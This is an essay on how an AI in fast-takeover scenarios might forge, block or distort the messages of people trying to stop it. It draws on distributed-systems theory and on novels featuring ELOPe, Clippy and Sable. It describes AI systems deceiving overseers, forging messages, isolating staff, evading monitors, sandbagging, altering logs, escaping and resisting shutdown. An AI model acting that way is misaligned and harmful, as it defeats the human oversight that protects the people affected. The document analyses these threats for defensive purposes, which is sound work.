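# Cutting off and deceiving human decision-makers in fast AI takeover scenarios

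## What it takes to cut off or deceive the people who could respond

A fast takeover is a scenario in which an AI system gains decisive power over humans within days to months, before institutions can adapt. The AI is normally misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Novelists, forecasters and policy researchers have written such scenarios. In some, the AI blocks, delays or forges messages so that the officials, engineers and allies who might have stopped it never organise a response. This step is easy to doubt, because people have phones, radios and colleagues nearby, and an attacker who wants to keep them from acting together has to deal with all of these at once.

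Some researchers also doubt that a takeover would be fast. A *Q&A* from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that humans would probably lose control of AI gradually and then suddenly, rather than overnight. An attacker might be able to stop a few hundred people from sharing what they know for a weekend, but would probably find it much harder to do so for a year.

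### Responses that need several people

Responding to a runaway AI can involve much more than switching off a computer. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from what such an AI needs to keep operating: data centres, networks, electric power, factories and robots. It proposes a series of escalating measures against an AI that actively resists. Staff first watch the system more closely and isolate single machines. Authorities then shut down clusters of computers, cut or divide networks, and coordinate with other governments. The most extreme measure is to shut down power and production, which would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Each step needs approval from a higher level of government than the one before.

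Almost none of the possible responses work if one person acts alone. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that strong AI systems run across many computers and can't be shut down from a single point. A manager who shuts down one data centre achieves little if copies of the AI are running in four others. A country that wants to disconnect its networks needs several operators to act within the same few hours, and warning an ally has no effect until someone there believes the warning.

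The responders would also have to decide, during the incident, whether it was an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an AI incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, people have to debate the question, so they need to be able to communicate with each other.

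### Five kinds of interference

Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that a model is copying itself to outside servers. She writes to the manager of a data centre and asks him to cut the power.

Interception is reading or stopping a message before it reaches the recipient. For example, if an engineer emails her manager a warning and the AI runs the company's mail server, the AI could find the email and delete it. Delaying the email by six hours would be less conspicuous. Fabrication is sending a false message, or altering a real one, so that it seems to come from someone the recipient trusts. The AI could send the manager a second email in the engineer's name, saying the first was part of a drill.

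Isolation means preventing people from reaching one another, whatever they believe. An engineer whose phone, email and chat all go dead can't reach a manager in another city. States have long done this to each other. In the First World War, a cable ship lifted Germany's overseas telegraph cables from the bed of the North Sea. The cryptographer Desmedt uses this episode in his lecture slides to introduce the mathematics of broken networks.

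Misinforming people means giving them a false picture of events while they can still communicate. For example, an engineer and a manager could talk for an hour over a working phone line, but both are looking at dashboards that the AI controls and that show nothing unusual.

Cutting communications, fabricating messages and misinforming people call for different defences. Authentication, which checks that a message comes from its claimed sender and hasn't been changed, works against fabrication but doesn't help when a phone line is dead. An out-of-band check, which confirms a message through a different channel, can expose a forged email with one phone call. Neither helps much against misinforming, because a colleague who believes a false story will repeat it sincerely on any channel.

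### The removal test

The removal test shows how much a scenario depends on interference with communications. An analyst removes that step, leaves the rest of the scenario unchanged, and considers whether the AI would still win. In the altered version, every message arrives promptly and unchanged, and comes from the person named as its sender.

The test has three possible results. The step is necessary if the humans, once they can talk, would have at least a serious chance of stopping the AI. It is helpful if the AI would still win, but later or at greater risk to itself. It is absent if the story has no such step to delete, as in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, where leaders hear the warnings and trust the AI anyway.

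The test needs to check for deception separately from message tampering, because a scenario can depend entirely on an AI lying to people whose messages to one another all get through. The result is also a judgement about how a fictional story would have gone under different conditions, so it shows what the plot depends on but not how likely the plot is.

### The coordinated attack problem

A result in computer science seems at first to make the attacker's job very easy. *Notes on data base operating systems* (Gray, 1978) introduced the underlying problem, and *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gave the analysis that later writers use.

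Two divisions of an army camp on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win only if they attack together, so neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Even if he gets through every time, the generals can never agree on an attack, because whoever sent the last message can't be sure it arrived.

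The two generals never manage to coordinate an attack. General A sends "attack at dawn", and B receives it. But A does not know that B received it, and B knows that A does not know, so B sends an acknowledgement. B now cannot be sure that the acknowledgement arrived, and if it did not, A will stay in camp. So A must acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on without end.

Halpern and Moses prove this by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack. With no messages, B has never heard of the plan. Now suppose that k messages are too few but that some scheme works with k+1. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the scheme guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general must attack even if the last message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and k messages would have been enough, which contradicts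 the assumption. So no finite number of messages is enough.

The generals lack common knowledge of the plan. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels, and a guaranteed simultaneous attack needs all of them. Relaxing the timing does not help. Halpern and Moses show that over an unreliable channel, no scheme can guarantee even that if one side attacks, the other will eventually follow.

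Making communication unreliable would not always be enough for an AI to prevent a response, although the generals' problem, taken literally, implies that the humans' own caution would then keep them from acting. People coordinate over bad telephone lines every day, because the generals' situation has several features that real responders can often escape.

One assumption is that the generals need a guarantee that they will act together. Halpern and Moses note that, given suitable assumptions about how often messengers get through, the generals can use a scheme in which, if one attacks, the other very probably does too. Randomised schemes can limit the risk of a mismatch even against an adversary who picks which messages to destroy. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) shows that the chance of the two sides acting differently can be as low as 1/R over R rounds of messages,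 or one in a hundred over a hundred rounds, and that no scheme does better.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein's email game, presented in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), is a good objection to relying on "very probably". Two players gain from a risky action only if circumstances favour it and both of them take it. Their computers automatically send confirmations back and forth, and each message has a small probability ε of getting lost. When the confirmations stop, a player can't tell whether the network lost his own last message or the reply to it. The probability that it lost his own is ε/(ε + (1−ε)ε), which is always more than half. So he plays safe, and by the same reasoning so does his partner, however many confirmations they have exchanged. Getting very near to common knowledge, in this sense, does not help them coordinate on the risky action.

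Exchanging more confirmations is a poor way to approach common knowledge. A better measure of how close a group has come is common p-belief, which *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) applies to the coordinated attack problem. Under common p-belief, everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) explains that under this kind of relaxation, people behave roughly as they would with full common knowledge. A meeting produces common p-belief easily because everyone in the room is nearly certain that everyone else heard, whereas a chain of emails always leaves someone at close to even odds on whether the last one arrived.

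Being in the same place matters so much because each person knows that the others have heard the same thing. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a father who tells a group of children that at least one of them has mud on their forehead. The children can all see mud already, but the announcement lets them work out something new because each now knows that the others heard it. Telling each child privately would not have helped. Strictly speaking, even the announcement falls short of common knowledge, since the children do not all take it in at the same instant. For most purposes, it is enough for everyone to learn something within a short, known interval.

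The generals also start without a plan. Halpern and Moses's proof depends on the assumption that neither side attacks if no message gets through. If the generals agree beforehand to attack at dawn unless they hear otherwise, the difficulty disappears. Gruetzemacher suggests that, in the worst cases, there may need to be similar rules under which operators shut down by default if nobody can reach the people in charge of infrastructure. OpenAI has adopted a small version of this. According to Axios, when OpenAI's monitoring system flags an agent as dangerous, the responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Under rules like these, an AI that jams the responders' discussion triggers the shutdown it wanted to avoid. It would have to stop the original alarm instead, which gives it fewer ways to interfere but is still possible.

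Finally, people don't need to be certain that others will act before they start if acting alone does some good, as it does with most warnings. A general who attacks alone loses his army, but an engineer who shuts down one cluster alone has still shut down a cluster, even if she may lose her job.

### Many channels and one failure

People who need only good odds, not certainty, that a message will get through can send it over more channels. Suppose they have k independent channels, meaning ones that share no equipment, software, power supply or staff whose failure would stop them all, and the AI blocks each with probability 0.9. It then blocks all of them with probability 0.9^k, which is about 0.59 for five channels and 0.12 for twenty. With twenty channels, even an attacker this capable would fail to silence the group about seven times in eight.

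These numbers are illustrations, and their weak point is the assumption that the channels are independent. A company may have email, chat, video calls and internet telephones that all rely on one login system and one fibre line, so the four channels are perhaps only one in practice. A common failure is a single fault or intrusion that disables or corrupts several channels at once, as when the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile and internet services together in 2022. If a common failure that stops every channel has probability c, the AI silences the group with probability c + (1−c) × 0.9^k. With c at 0.5, the probabilities are as follows.

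| Number of channels | AI blocks all, no common failure | AI blocks all, common failure with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 80% |
| 20 | 12% | 56% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50% |

The right-hand column never falls below 50%, however many channels are added. Going from twenty channels to fifty lowers the AI's chances by six percentage points. Keeping twenty channels but cutting the probability of a common failure from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers them by thirty-five points, to about 21%. Defenders should therefore care less about how many channels they have than about whether at least a few share nothing with the rest. Walking across the corridor qualifies, and a battery-powered radio might too, if someone at the other end has one and is listening.

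### Forged messages and signatures

An attacker that can forge messages is harder to defend against than one that can only block them. If the attacker controls t channels and can only block messages, the defenders need t+1 channels, which leaves at least one the attacker doesn't control. If it can also forge messages, t+1 channels are not enough, because a manager might receive "cut the power" on one channel and "ignore that, it was a drill" on several others, with no way to tell which is real.

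*The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) shows that for all of a network's honest members to reach agreement when some members may lie, the liars must number less than a third of the members and less than half of the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network in two. For a single message and t liars, the second condition comes down to having 2t+1 routes with no relay in common. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) explains why. The sender sends the same message along every route, and the recipient believes the majority. The adversary can corrupt at most t copies, so the t+1 or more good copies outvote them. With only 2t routes, the adversary can force a tie. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission* (Dolev, Dwork and colleagues, 1993) extends this work to messages that must also stay secret.

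Digital signatures again reduce the number of separate channels needed. The sender signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text. The recipient discards any message that fails the check, so the adversary can again only block messages. *Reliable Communication in Hybrid Authentication and Trust Models* (Chotkan, Cox and colleagues, 2024) gives the requirement as 2t+1 channels for unsigned messages and t+1 for signed ones, where t is the number of channels the adversary controls. Against an AI that controls ten channels, an organisation would need 21 channels without signatures or 11 with them, and keys cost less than the extra cables.

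The rules that Chotkan and colleagues analyse guarantee that a message arriving from an honest sender was really sent by that sender, but the guarantee doesn't cover a sender whose machine the adversary controls. A signature proves only that somebody used a key. If the AI has copied the engineer's key, it can sign as the engineer. If it controls her laptop, it can show her one text on the screen and have the laptop sign another, without copying the key. An AI that controls the recipient's device can also pass off a forged message, because that device reports whether the signature is valid. Special chips that guard keys from the rest of the computer make copying harder, but Chotkan and colleagues point out that such chips still rely on the host computer to reach the network.

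Signatures also need a directory that records whose key is whose. *Practical Byzantine Reliable Broadcast on Partially Connected Networks* (2021) lists this trusted infrastructure among the drawbacks of using signatures. Whoever controls the directory can register a new key under the engineer's name, and then every signed channel fails together. People seldom look for a common failure there. An AI that administers the company's keys and laptops from inside would be much better placed to exploit it than one breaking in from outside.

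Cryptography can still help. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, argue that even a superintelligence would have to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Gruetzemacher builds on their work and describes the aim as pushing such an AI towards methods that have a real chance of failing or being detected, such as persuading humans.

### Deceiving everyone

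A response to a rogue AI could easily involve several hundred engineers, officials and network operators, and a first calculation suggests that a plan to deceive all of them would probably fail. Suppose the AI can deceive any given person with probability 0.99 and the attempts are independent. The probability that it deceives all of 100 people is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 500 people, it is under 1%. To have even odds of deceiving all 500, the AI would need to succeed with each person about 99.86% of the time.

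There are two strong replies. The first is that people's chances of being deceived are not independent. If five hundred people trust the same dashboard, one lie deceives them all. Uncertainty about the AI's skill has a similar effect. Suppose the AI is equally likely to have a 99.99% success rate or a 90% success rate with each person. Its average success rate is about 95%, and 0.95^500 is practically zero. But the true chance that it deceives all 500 people is about 48%, because at the higher rate it would do so about 95% of the time. Multiplying the average rate across many people can therefore greatly understate the danger.

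Dependence can also help the defenders. People who are free to talk share what they have found out, and one engineer with a convincing log file may correct a whole department's false beliefs in an afternoon. An AI that relies on misinforming people therefore has a reason to isolate them as well, or to make sure that nobody listens to the engineer.

One undeceived person may not be believed, so the AI's prospects depend heavily on how many people must see through the deception before anyone acts. If the AI has a 99% chance of deceiving each of the 500 people, about five will see through it on average. The chance that at least one does is over 99%, so the AI almost certainly fails if any one of them can stop the machines. If five must see through it independently, the AI fails about 56% of the time, and if ten must, it fails about 3% of the time.

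Organisations do not give everyone a switch because more switches mean more false alarms. By the same arithmetic, if each of 500 people has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, a year with no false alarm is as unlikely as an AI that deceives them all. For the widest shutdowns, where a mistake could itself be a catastrophe, Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence and approval at the highest political level. The lone engineer with the log file then has to persuade people who have already heard several false warnings and who can ask the AI whether this one is right.

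## Avogadro Corp: a company's email system forges its staff's messages

In William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011), an AI acquires servers, staff, money and weapons, mainly by tampering with one company's email. At first it doesn't have to silence anyone, and the people it deceives could usually expose a false request by asking about it in person, so the plot is a good test of how far fabrication alone might take an attacker.

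Hertling, a programmer, wanted the story to be plausible. Hertling (2014) recalled in *the lost kickstarter campaign* that a friend had argued over lunch that programmers weren't smart enough to create an intelligence equal to their own, and had challenged him to describe how it could happen. His answer extrapolated from programming techniques already in use. He wrote the first draft in December 2009, years before chatbots could write a passable business email.

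### From better wording to forged requests

Avogadro is a thinly disguised Google. It runs a mail service called AvoMail and makes office software and a phone operating system. One of its developers, David Ryan, leads the Email Language Optimization Project, or ELOPe, which suggests wording that is more likely to get the writer of an email what they want. AvoMail can analyse all the mail that passes through it. A review on the website Fourmilab explains that this lets ELOPe study a recipient's earlier exchanges and tailor its suggestions to that person. In the pilot test, the improved messages worked even on project members who knew ELOPe had improved them.

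The project needs thousands of times more servers than any other at the company, and Ryan has hidden this from the executives. The head of the division that runs AvoMail wants the spare capacity back to keep the mail service reliable, and gives the team two weeks to reduce ELOPe's server use or lose the servers.

A few days before the deadline, Ryan and his chief architect, Mike Williams, still have no way to make ELOPe efficient. Ryan stays up late and gives it a hidden directive to maximise the project's success, and lets it rewrite any company email that mentions ELOPe. The original product showed writers suggestions that served their own purposes, but ELOPe now edits their emails to benefit its own project, without their knowledge. For example, a manager might write that ELOPe should lose its servers in January, and his colleague might read that they should review the matter in January.

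ELOPe soon goes from editing emails to writing its own, because a new message can serve the goal Ryan's directive gave it just as well as an altered one. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Book Review: The Singularity Series by William Hertling* describes how, as ELOPe gains access to more data about people, it composes emails that persuade them to do what it wants. It appeals to some people's pride and to other people's logic, and often understands their motives better than their closest friends do.

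The first results please everyone on the team. Other divisions give up 5,000 servers to the project, and high-performance computing experts help with the code. Innocuous emails then persuade developers to build software that connects other company systems to ELOPe. ELOPe was built to improve email, but it comes to read employees' private chats and listen to their phone calls, according to *Cyber Canon Book Review* (Howitt, 2019), a review for a security company's blog.

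ELOPe then seeks money and physical protection. It redirects company funds and reassigns staff. Puzzling orders go out for major upgrades to Avogadro's offshore data centres, which float on barges. Wayland (2012), reviewing the novel for a science fiction newsletter, mentions requests to arm an offshore data centre with remote-controlled weapons. People who look too closely at the project lose access to their accounts or get sent on pointless errands, and Cothern's *Entertaining and Thrilling* also lists murder among ELOPe's methods. Outside the company, ELOPe issues fake press releases that manipulate other businesses and countries.

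The staff have several reasons not to notice. Each request seems to come from someone they know and asks for something that a large company does every week, such as moving servers or hiring a specialist. Much of the story also takes place around Christmas, when Avogadro closes for two weeks and few colleagues are around to ask. Ryan, the one person who knows that ELOPe is altering email, has good reason to keep quiet, because he would have to admit that he misled the executives about the servers and then secretly gave a program access to the whole company's mail.

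Altered messages are also harder to catch than invented ones. If ELOPe invents a request from a manager, the recipient can expose it by asking the manager in person, "Did you ask for these servers?" But if ELOPe has rewritten a real email, the manager remembers sending an email about servers and says yes. Checking outside email then works only if the two people compare what the message said, which few people would think to do with a colleague they trust.

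### What the staff find out, and when

The company's auditor, Gene Keyes, distrusts computers and works from printouts because "paper doesn't change". While the building is empty for the holidays, he finds one financial discrepancy after another, all pointing the same way, and collects the evidence for senior management. ELOPe can alter the company's electronic records but not a page Keyes printed in November, so his paper files are a kind of independent channel for information from the past.

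Williams realises that something is wrong when ELOPe lures him to Wisconsin, out of contact, just when Ryan needs him. Here ELOPe turns from fabricating messages to isolating people. Isolation is much easier to notice, because someone who has flown across the country for nothing will want to know who sent him, whereas a slightly reworded email gives its reader no reason for suspicion.

Each of the three men then knows part of the explanation. Ryan knows about the directive and has found that he can no longer remove his code. Keyes can show where the money went, and Williams knows that something wanted him out of the way. They need to put these facts together, but ELOPe can read chats and listen to phone calls, so about the only safe ways to do it are talking in person and passing paper by hand.

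The three do join forces and take increasingly drastic steps to shut ELOPe down, but it anticipates and blocks every one. They have solved the problem of the two generals, in that they know what they face and can act together, but only after ELOPe has gained weapons and spread beyond Avogadro's servers.

They also begin to doubt that they should act. Williams notices in the news that ELOPe has been fostering peace agreements and steadying financial markets, and Hertling raises the question in his synopsis of whether the humans should even try to win. In the sequel, set ten years later, ELOPe still exists and runs its own data centres. Fourmilab's *Books by Hertling, William* calls it largely benign by that time, although its existence is still a secret and Avogadro's chief executive has become president of the United States, probably with ELOPe's help. This is a takeover only in a loose sense,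 because ELOPe very quickly gains a great deal of power over people but then mostly leaves them alone.

### Removing the forged messages

The removal test gives different results at different points in the story. At the beginning, the forged messages are necessary. ELOPe could only propose wording at that stage, and it had no robots, money or access to other systems. If every email at Avogadro had arrived as its sender wrote it from the first day, the executive would have taken back his servers after two weeks.

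ELOPe's wording persuaded people even when they knew where it came from, so Ryan could have used it openly to write his own appeal for more time, and he might well have got it. The appeal would have carried his name, so the managers who lost 5,000 servers would have known whom to complain to. Honest persuasion might have saved the project without letting ELOPe act freely throughout the company.

By the end, the forged messages still help ELOPe, but it no longer needs them. It has used them to acquire armed data centres, copies on outside machines and access to phone calls, and it would have kept all of these even if the staff had made email trustworthy again in the last weeks. If Keyes had visited the right manager in the first week, that might have stopped ELOPe. A month later, the manager could no longer have switched it off.

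In the sequel, *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012), a self-evolving computer virus isolates people without trying to deceive them, which is roughly the opposite of ELOPe's approach. It spreads to most of the world's devices while its teenage creator sleeps, and stops telephones, vehicles and electronic locks from working. Everyone knows at once that something has gone badly wrong, and the creator and his friends set out to fight the virus with old technology that it can't exploit. By contrast, people cooperate with ELOPe for weeks because nothing seems to be broken.

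### How realistic the assumptions are

The plot depends on people doing expensive things because they were told to by email. Howitt finds this believable, and notes that all of ELOPe's tricks are social engineering attacks (ones that manipulate people rather than machines) that most security professionals have already seen. A Goodreads reader with many years in the technology industry doubted only how quickly the company bought things, then conceded that ELOPe might have arranged that too. Their view seems about right for servers, which a company like Avogadro moves around all the time, but it is much less convincing for the weapons. A supplier asked to arm a barge would want a contract, a licence and probably a site visit, and at least one of those would involve meeting someone from Avogadro who had never heard of the order.

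The plot also depends on people confirming very little in person. Small risks add up over many requests, just as they do over many people. If ELOPe sends 100 forged requests, and each has a 2% chance of coming up in conversation with the supposed sender in a way that reveals the forgery, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will. Even that conversation may lead to nothing, since people are quick to blame a misunderstanding or their own memory. Cothern complains that the characters react rather mildly to their situation, but people who come across a single odd email probably would.

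Hertling's other large assumption is that one company carries most of the messages. Within a single workplace, this is at least as true now as it was in 2011, because many employers buy their mail, chat, calendars, documents and video calls together from Microsoft or Google. An employee who checks a doubtful email against the shared calendar, or asks about it in the chat, may be relying on the same provider that carried the email. The assumption holds less well between organisations. A government ministry, a power company and a rival AI developer may well use different systems, which ELOPe can reach only from the outside, as it does with its press releases.

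Another part of the story has become more realistic with the spread of AI assistants. Gmail and Outlook now offer ones that draft replies and summarise long threads, so software often comes between what one person writes and what another reads. Most of these assistants are still much weaker than ELOPe. They normally show the user a draft before it goes out, as ELOPe did before Ryan's change. An assistant with access to one employee's mailbox also can't rewrite the messages in everyone else's, whereas ELOPe ran inside the mail service.

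The gap narrows when assistants can send mail without asking, and AI agents have already sent false messages on their own initiative. But a summary may be the closest thing to ELOPe's original trick. Suppose an engineer emails her manager to warn that a model is copying itself to outside servers, and his assistant summarises the message as a routine report about server use. The email is unaltered, and if she signed it, the signature is still valid. Authentication can't help the manager, though, because it protects only the email, and he read the summary instead. Unlike Avogadro's staff, he still has the original in his inbox if something prompts him to check.

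### Voices and typewriters in *Mission: Impossible*

The film *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) gives its AI, called the Entity, a wider range of forgeries. In the opening scene, the crew of a Russian submarine see an attacking vessel on their instruments and fire a torpedo at it. The vessel doesn't exist, and the torpedo turns back and sinks the submarine. Later, a colleague is directing the hero through an earpiece as he runs through Venice at night, and the Entity imitates the colleague's voice and sends him the wrong way.

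ELOPe's victims have days to check a request, but mostly don't bother. The submarine's crew and the man in Venice have seconds, and the Entity controls the channel they would use to check. Forgery works much better against people in a hurry, as the responders in a fast takeover would nearly always be. A code word agreed in advance would have helped in Venice, provided the Entity hadn't overheard it.

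The officials in the film respond much as Keyes does, by having a roomful of typists copy the intelligence agencies' digital records onto paper before the Entity can change them. The copies can later show that somebody altered a file, which is how Keyes catches ELOPe, but paper is far too slow to direct a man through Venice or warn a submarine. The copies also include any changes the Entity made before the typists started, so the officials need to know roughly when it first got in.

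## Clippy and Sable: escaped AIs that distract people or stay hidden

ELOPe forges messages to get people to do things for it, while the AI in Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) forges them mostly to keep people too busy and too suspicious of each other to stop it. Gwern wrote this short story to help readers imagine a very fast takeover using only kinds of machine learning known at the time. The plot covers a month, and the humans have more or less lost by the end of the first week.

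### Clippy's first week

A researcher at MoogleBook, an invented technology company, leaves an experiment running overnight. The run is just small enough to avoid an international agreement that would have required a month's notice and an ethics review. At about three in the morning, with nobody watching, the system becomes able to think of itself as an agent in a world. It has read old internet writing about Clippy, an evil AI that turns on its creators to make paperclips, and it begins to suspect that it is Clippy. It pursues only the reward score from its training software. It works out that an AI in control of the world's computers could set that score as high as it liked, and that nobody could then switch it off.

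Clippy escapes through a badly written website that its training lets it visit. It now has a single copy of itself on someone else's cloud server and doesn't know whether anyone at MoogleBook has noticed. If nobody has, it would do best to hide for years, but if somebody has, hiding with only one copy would be fatal. Clippy decides to move fast, which Gwern describes as the biggest mistake it ever makes.

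| Day | What Clippy does | What people notice or do |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | Exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency to create coins for itself, and sells them | Nothing |
| Saturday | Spends the money on renting computing power | Traders and developers find the flaw, too late |
| Sunday | Finds a flaw in the Linux operating system and takes over about a billion devices | Nothing |
| Monday | Attacks security researchers online, starts quarrels, imitates presidents and disables a government AI | Researchers study a strange new computer worm, and the government AI warns its managers |
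| Tuesday | Takes over a secret supercomputer and starts training a much larger successor | Network operators start blocking suspicious addresses |
| Wednesday | Continues the training | Someone takes apart the software on one infected device, and a few people realise that a powerful AI is loose |
| Thursday | Finishes its successor, Clippy2 | Operators shut down large parts of the internet |
| Friday | Copies Clippy2 across its machines | The shutdown causes a worldwide recession |

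Clippy2 is at least as capable as the best humans at almost everything. It goes on to destroy humanity with swarms of microscopic machines that copy themselves.

### Forged posts, quarrels and imitations

By Monday, security researchers have begun to analyse the worm that carried Clippy onto the billion devices. Clippy ruins their reputations rather than trying to stop them from contacting one another. It studies collections of hateful posts and publishes similar ones in the researchers' names. The researchers say somebody has hacked their accounts, but their employers don't believe it because the posts sound just like the researchers. A few people suggest that the scandals are part of an attack connected with the worm, but everyone else takes this for a desperate excuse.

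Authentication would do little to help these researchers. A researcher can use a digital signature to prove that she wrote a post, but not to prove that she didn't write an unsigned one. Meeting her manager in person wouldn't help much either, because he would still have to decide whether she was lying when she denied writing it.

Clippy also floods people with arguments. Each copy can write a reply every second, but it makes each person wait about an hour for an answer because faster replies would look odd. One copy can therefore keep more than 3,600 people arguing, and about 2.3 million copies could argue with everyone on Earth, using only about 0.25% of Clippy's devices. Each person gets attacks and ideologies designed for them, and those who resist may face blackmail, sometimes with real secrets from their phones. The MoogleBook researcher had planned to follow up loose ends from his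 paper on Monday, but he spends the day arguing online about whether the United States should intervene in Portugal, and his colleagues also get little done.

Distraction leaves the researcher with no attention to spare for the AI. It differs from isolation because he could still ring anyone he likes, and from misinforming because he needn't believe anything false about the AI. It is also the easiest kind of interference to escape, since people can stop reading. An emergency operations centre has staff on duty and telephone lines for official business, and few people there would delay a shutdown to win an argument. The quarrels probably distract people effectively on Monday, when hardly anyone knows there is an emergency, and much less so from Wednesday.

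Clippy builds imitations of presidents and other important people by training models on everything they and their associates have ever written or said online. It uses the imitations to send the associates confusing messages, and human impostors have since done much the same with real officials. Clippy also practices on the imitations, trying deceptive messages on the imitation president until one works and then sending that one to the real president. The aim may be to steal a password or to make the president paranoid. An aide could expose a forged message with a phone call, but a paranoid president may not believe the aide.

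### A correct warning that managers double-check

The people in the story have their own AI, LevAIthan, a government system about a hundred times the size of the experiment that produced Clippy. It starts up on Monday, when markets and social media begin to behave strangely. Its designers divided it into many weak models that must pass their work to one another in readable language, and they sometimes swap in a human for one of the models so that no hidden message can survive. This makes LevAIthan safe but very slow. In its summary, it tells the laboratory's managers to "push the big red button now, you monkeys", but it needs most of the day to reach that conclusion.

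The warning is correct and reaches the right office unaltered, but the managers have no authority to push any button. They are allowed to rule out a false alarm before disturbing their superiors, so they run LevAIthan again and start to audit gigabytes of its reasoning.

Clippy attacks before they finish. It sends hijacked drones, along with bomb threats and a manifesto that make the attack look like environmental terrorism. The laboratory's safety devices detect fire, a power failure and strange network traffic, and set off small explosive charges that cut LevAIthan's power and connections. Firefighters and soldiers then respond to what they think is a terrorist attack, and nobody can repair the machine.

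Gwern wrote this as satire, but it is probably the most believable of the human failures. Without the kind of clear emergency threshold that the RAND researchers found missing, a manager will naturally want to check. The managers also chose a poor check, because running the same system again on the same data may repeat the fault they were worried about. Calling two or three network operators to ask whether they had seen anything odd that day would have been quicker and much closer to an out-of-band check. The managers would still have needed someone senior to act on the answer.

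### People cut themselves off

On Thursday, the better-organised parts of the internet carry out old emergency plans and disconnect. Clippy hasn't isolated anyone before the humans do it themselves. Gwern judges that the shutdown helps Clippy on balance. The large companies that obey the rules go offline, which causes a recession, while most individual networks keep running. Some governments denounce the shutdown as a Western provocation. Cryptocurrency users and bored gamers look for ways around it.

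The attempt to cut Clippy off fails because there are too many cables, satellites, microwave links and small wireless networks to close. Many independent channels make people hard to silence, and they protect Clippy in the same way. Even if operators had a 90% chance of closing any given link, they would probably miss at least one link out of twenty, and the internet has far more than twenty.

Clippy also needs less from the network than people do. It can use almost any open link, and a group of its copies that is cut off can keep working alone. A hospital needs to reach its own suppliers, and a minister needs to reach the few officials who can act. Losing half of all links at random could therefore ruin a human response while only slowing the AI.

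Gwern supports this with the failure of countries such as Russia, China and North Korea to seal off their networks after decades of preparation. The comparison is fair, but those governments wanted to control what their citizens read while keeping the electricity on. Cutting the electricity would stop far more of Clippy's machines, though it would cause the terrible human harm that Gruetzemacher describes. Clippy2 is also ready on the day of the shutdown, so the same plans would have been more useful earlier, on Tuesday.

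### What Clippy's interference gains it

If Clippy had left people's communications alone, the researchers would have kept their jobs and not lost Monday. They might have worked out by that evening what a few people realised on Wednesday. Those two days matter a lot because Clippy2 trains from Tuesday to Thursday, and Gwern says that humans would normally shut down a network of hijacked devices long before it could train a model that large. An earlier alarm might have spoiled the training, but it would still have led to the same incomplete shutdown of a billion devices, and Clippy would still have had the drones. By the removal test, the interference is helpful but probably not necessary.

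Clippy's deception of cloud companies' sales staff seems to matter more. On Saturday, it wants more computing power than the companies will rent to a new customer without a conversation, so it joins video calls with an invented face and makes small talk. Without those calls, it would have had much less computing power on Sunday to search for the flaw in Linux. Nobody interfered with the sales staff's messages to one another, but the staff had no reason to discuss a customer who appeared to have a bad webcam.

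The result also depends on who else has a strong AI. A commenter in *It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, found it somewhat implausible that one engineer could train Clippy in a world without many specialised models. If defenders had such models, one might have found the flaw in Linux first, and others could have filtered out most of the quarrels.

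### Sable stays hidden

Sable, the AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), stays hidden, an option that Clippy rejected. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superhuman AI, and Soares is its president. Most of the book argues that such an AI would kill everyone, and three chapters in the middle tell Sable's story as an example.

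SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarises the plot, in which a company named Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 AI chips for 16 hours to see how it does on hard mathematical problems. Sable reasons in lists of numbers rather than words. After an hour, its reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring, which worked on earlier patterns of thought, no longer recognises plans to escape.

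Sable has no internet access, but it knows that Galvanic will train it further on whatever thinking solves the problems. So while it solves a few of them, it keeps repeating the thoughts it wants its later versions to have. It avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was still open when the book came out, because a proof would attract too much attention. The engineers are pleased with the results, carry out the training, and release Sable to corporate customers a few days later.

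The customers' copies of Sable begin to work together. They steal the file that contains Sable and run it on 2,000 chips that nobody is watching. Sable then breaks into Galvanic, replaces a smaller model named Sable-mini with its own design, and alters the logs to hide the intrusion. Galvanic releases Sable-mini to the public, which puts Sable in touch with people all over the world.

For two months, Sable collects money, helpers and equipment. It befriends lonely people, gives criminals better tools, and does remote freelance work under false identities, using an AI-generated face in job interviews. After another three months, its main concern becomes competing AIs, and it sabotages the companies building them. It then gets a virus released from a laboratory in San Francisco. The infection feels like a mild cold and causes cancer about a month later.

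Sable uses the plague to choose who survives. Every suitable chip in the world runs Sable-mini, because it can design a cure for an individual patient in about an hour. Robots replace the workers who die. Three years after leaving Galvanic, Sable learns to improve itself safely, becomes vastly more intelligent, and uses up the Earth for its own purposes.

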